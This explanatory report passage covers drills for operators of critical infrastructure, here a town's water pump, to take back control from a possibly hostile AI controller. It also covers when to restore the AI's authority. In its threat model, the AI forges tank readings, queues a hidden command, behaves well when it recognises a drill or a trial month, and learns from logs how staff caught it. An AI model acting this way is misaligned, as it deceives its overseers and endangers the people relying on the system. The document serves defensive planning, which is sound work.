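NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends drills and simulations of detection, response and recovery, as well as plans. It is voluntary guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions, including by operating physical equipment in unauthorised ways. It is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident excludes agents hijacked by outsiders, but an infrastructure drill has to cover those too.

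Existing exercises often leave out plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, the people who matter most. Help Net Security reports that leaders required them in only 58 percent of their industrial tabletop exercises, compared with 83 percent for office IT security staff.

Operators can run exercises on live equipment. In 2026, an Indian power company rehearsed restarting a 500-megawatt coal-fired station after a blackout, using power from a hydroelectric plant. Free Press Journal's *MPPGCL’s First-Ever Black Start Drill Proves It’s Blackout-Ready* reports that the drill ran from 11:30 a.m. to 1:51 p.m. The teams followed a set sequence, so the drill is better evidence of how long restoration takes than of how quickly staff would notice that they needed it.

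A drill for a hostile controller should be harder in several ways:

| Condition | At the tank | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Only a manager and a safety observer know the date | Staff take hours to notice |
| False displays | The screen shows a steady 4 metres while the float's display shows a simulated fall | Staff trust the screen |
| Realistic load | It takes place on a weekday evening, with use at 450 cubic metres an hour | Too few people are free |
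| Queued actions | A command will switch on a lamp at the station at midnight | Staff miss a waiting command |
| AI still running | The controller keeps offering plausible advice | Staff go back to relying on it |
| Missing help | The vendor and the most experienced operator do not answer the phone | The plan depends on one person |

The real tank stays at a safe level throughout. The observer watches its true readings, stops the drill if they fall below 3 metres, and hands a card with the simulated level to anyone who goes to look at the water. People should play the hostile controller, since NIST, NSA and CISA advise against using AI for such attacks where it could harm critical systems.

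The lamp applies an idea from Tsipursky, who wants drills to withdraw an agent's permission halfway through a task and then check independently that nothing continued. He doesn't consider a green light on the dashboard sufficient evidence. If several agents share the work, they should all be running during the drill, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

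The results might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:10 p.m. | The screen begins to show a false level |
| 8:40 p.m. | An operator notices that the float disagrees |
| 8:55 p.m. | The operator orders a switchover |
| 9:40 p.m. | The crew reaches the station |
| 10:05 p.m. | Independent sensors confirm local control |

The response took 3 hours and 55 minutes. If the pump had stopped at 6:10 with 4 metres in the tank, the water would have lasted 4 hours and 27 minutes, so the town passes with about half an hour to spare. If a hostile controller had first let the water fall to 3 metres, it would have run out after 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the town would have failed. The score should use the lower starting level if the controller could plausibly have caused it. If the lamp comes on at midnight, the town has also failed, even though it had enough water.

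Passing one drill is weak evidence that the switch works. A scheme that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent, the company needs 59 passes in a row, or almost 15 years of quarterly drills. It can test the local part faster by switching 59 randomly chosen stations once each, but that doesn't measure how quickly the control room notices a problem.

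Passing a drill also doesn't show that staff would detect a more convincing forgery than the drill team's. The controller might also recognise the drill and not interfere with the fallback during it. A failed drill is easier to interpret, because staff who cannot switch in time against a mock attack are unlikely to do better against a real one.

### Returning authority to the controller

After a real switchover, managers will want the AI's savings back, but a trial month without problems is weak evidence for restoring the AI. Suppose the probability of hostility was 2 percent, and a hostile controller would behave perfectly during a month's trial nine times out of ten. A clean month then lowers the probability only to 1.8 percent, still far above the town's 0.1 percent threshold.

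Finding the cause can change the probability much more. If engineers show that a loose wire produced the odd readings, those readings are no longer evidence against the controller. After an intrusion, they can install a verified copy, but that won't help if they suspect the model itself.

If the cause stays unknown, the town can restore the controller with tighter limits on what it can do. Suppose those limits cap the damage from a hostile controller at $100,000, and staying on the fallback would cost $10,000. Restoring the controller then makes sense if the probability that it is hostile is below about 9 percent. At 1.8 percent, the town could restore it, provided that the limits are enforced in hardware or on a computer the controller cannot reach.

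Organisations should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that they should resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. Before returning control to the AI, an infrastructure operator also has to repair the fallback, recharge its battery, make a new offline copy and rehearse the switch again.

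Authority should then return to the AI in steps. The AI might first give advice while people run the pump, then control it within narrow limits with a crew on call, and regain wider limits only after another review. Mail & Guardian argues that repairing a failed data feed should not automatically restore the AI's earlier permissions. The same should apply to repairing a gauge at the tank. Each step needs its own approval, which lapses on a set date unless someone renews it.

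The controller may also have learned from the switchover. Its logs could show which reading made staff suspicious, which path they closed last and how long the crew took to arrive. Before returning it to service, staff should cut off its access to those records, replace the keys and passwords, and change any part of the procedure that depended on surprise.
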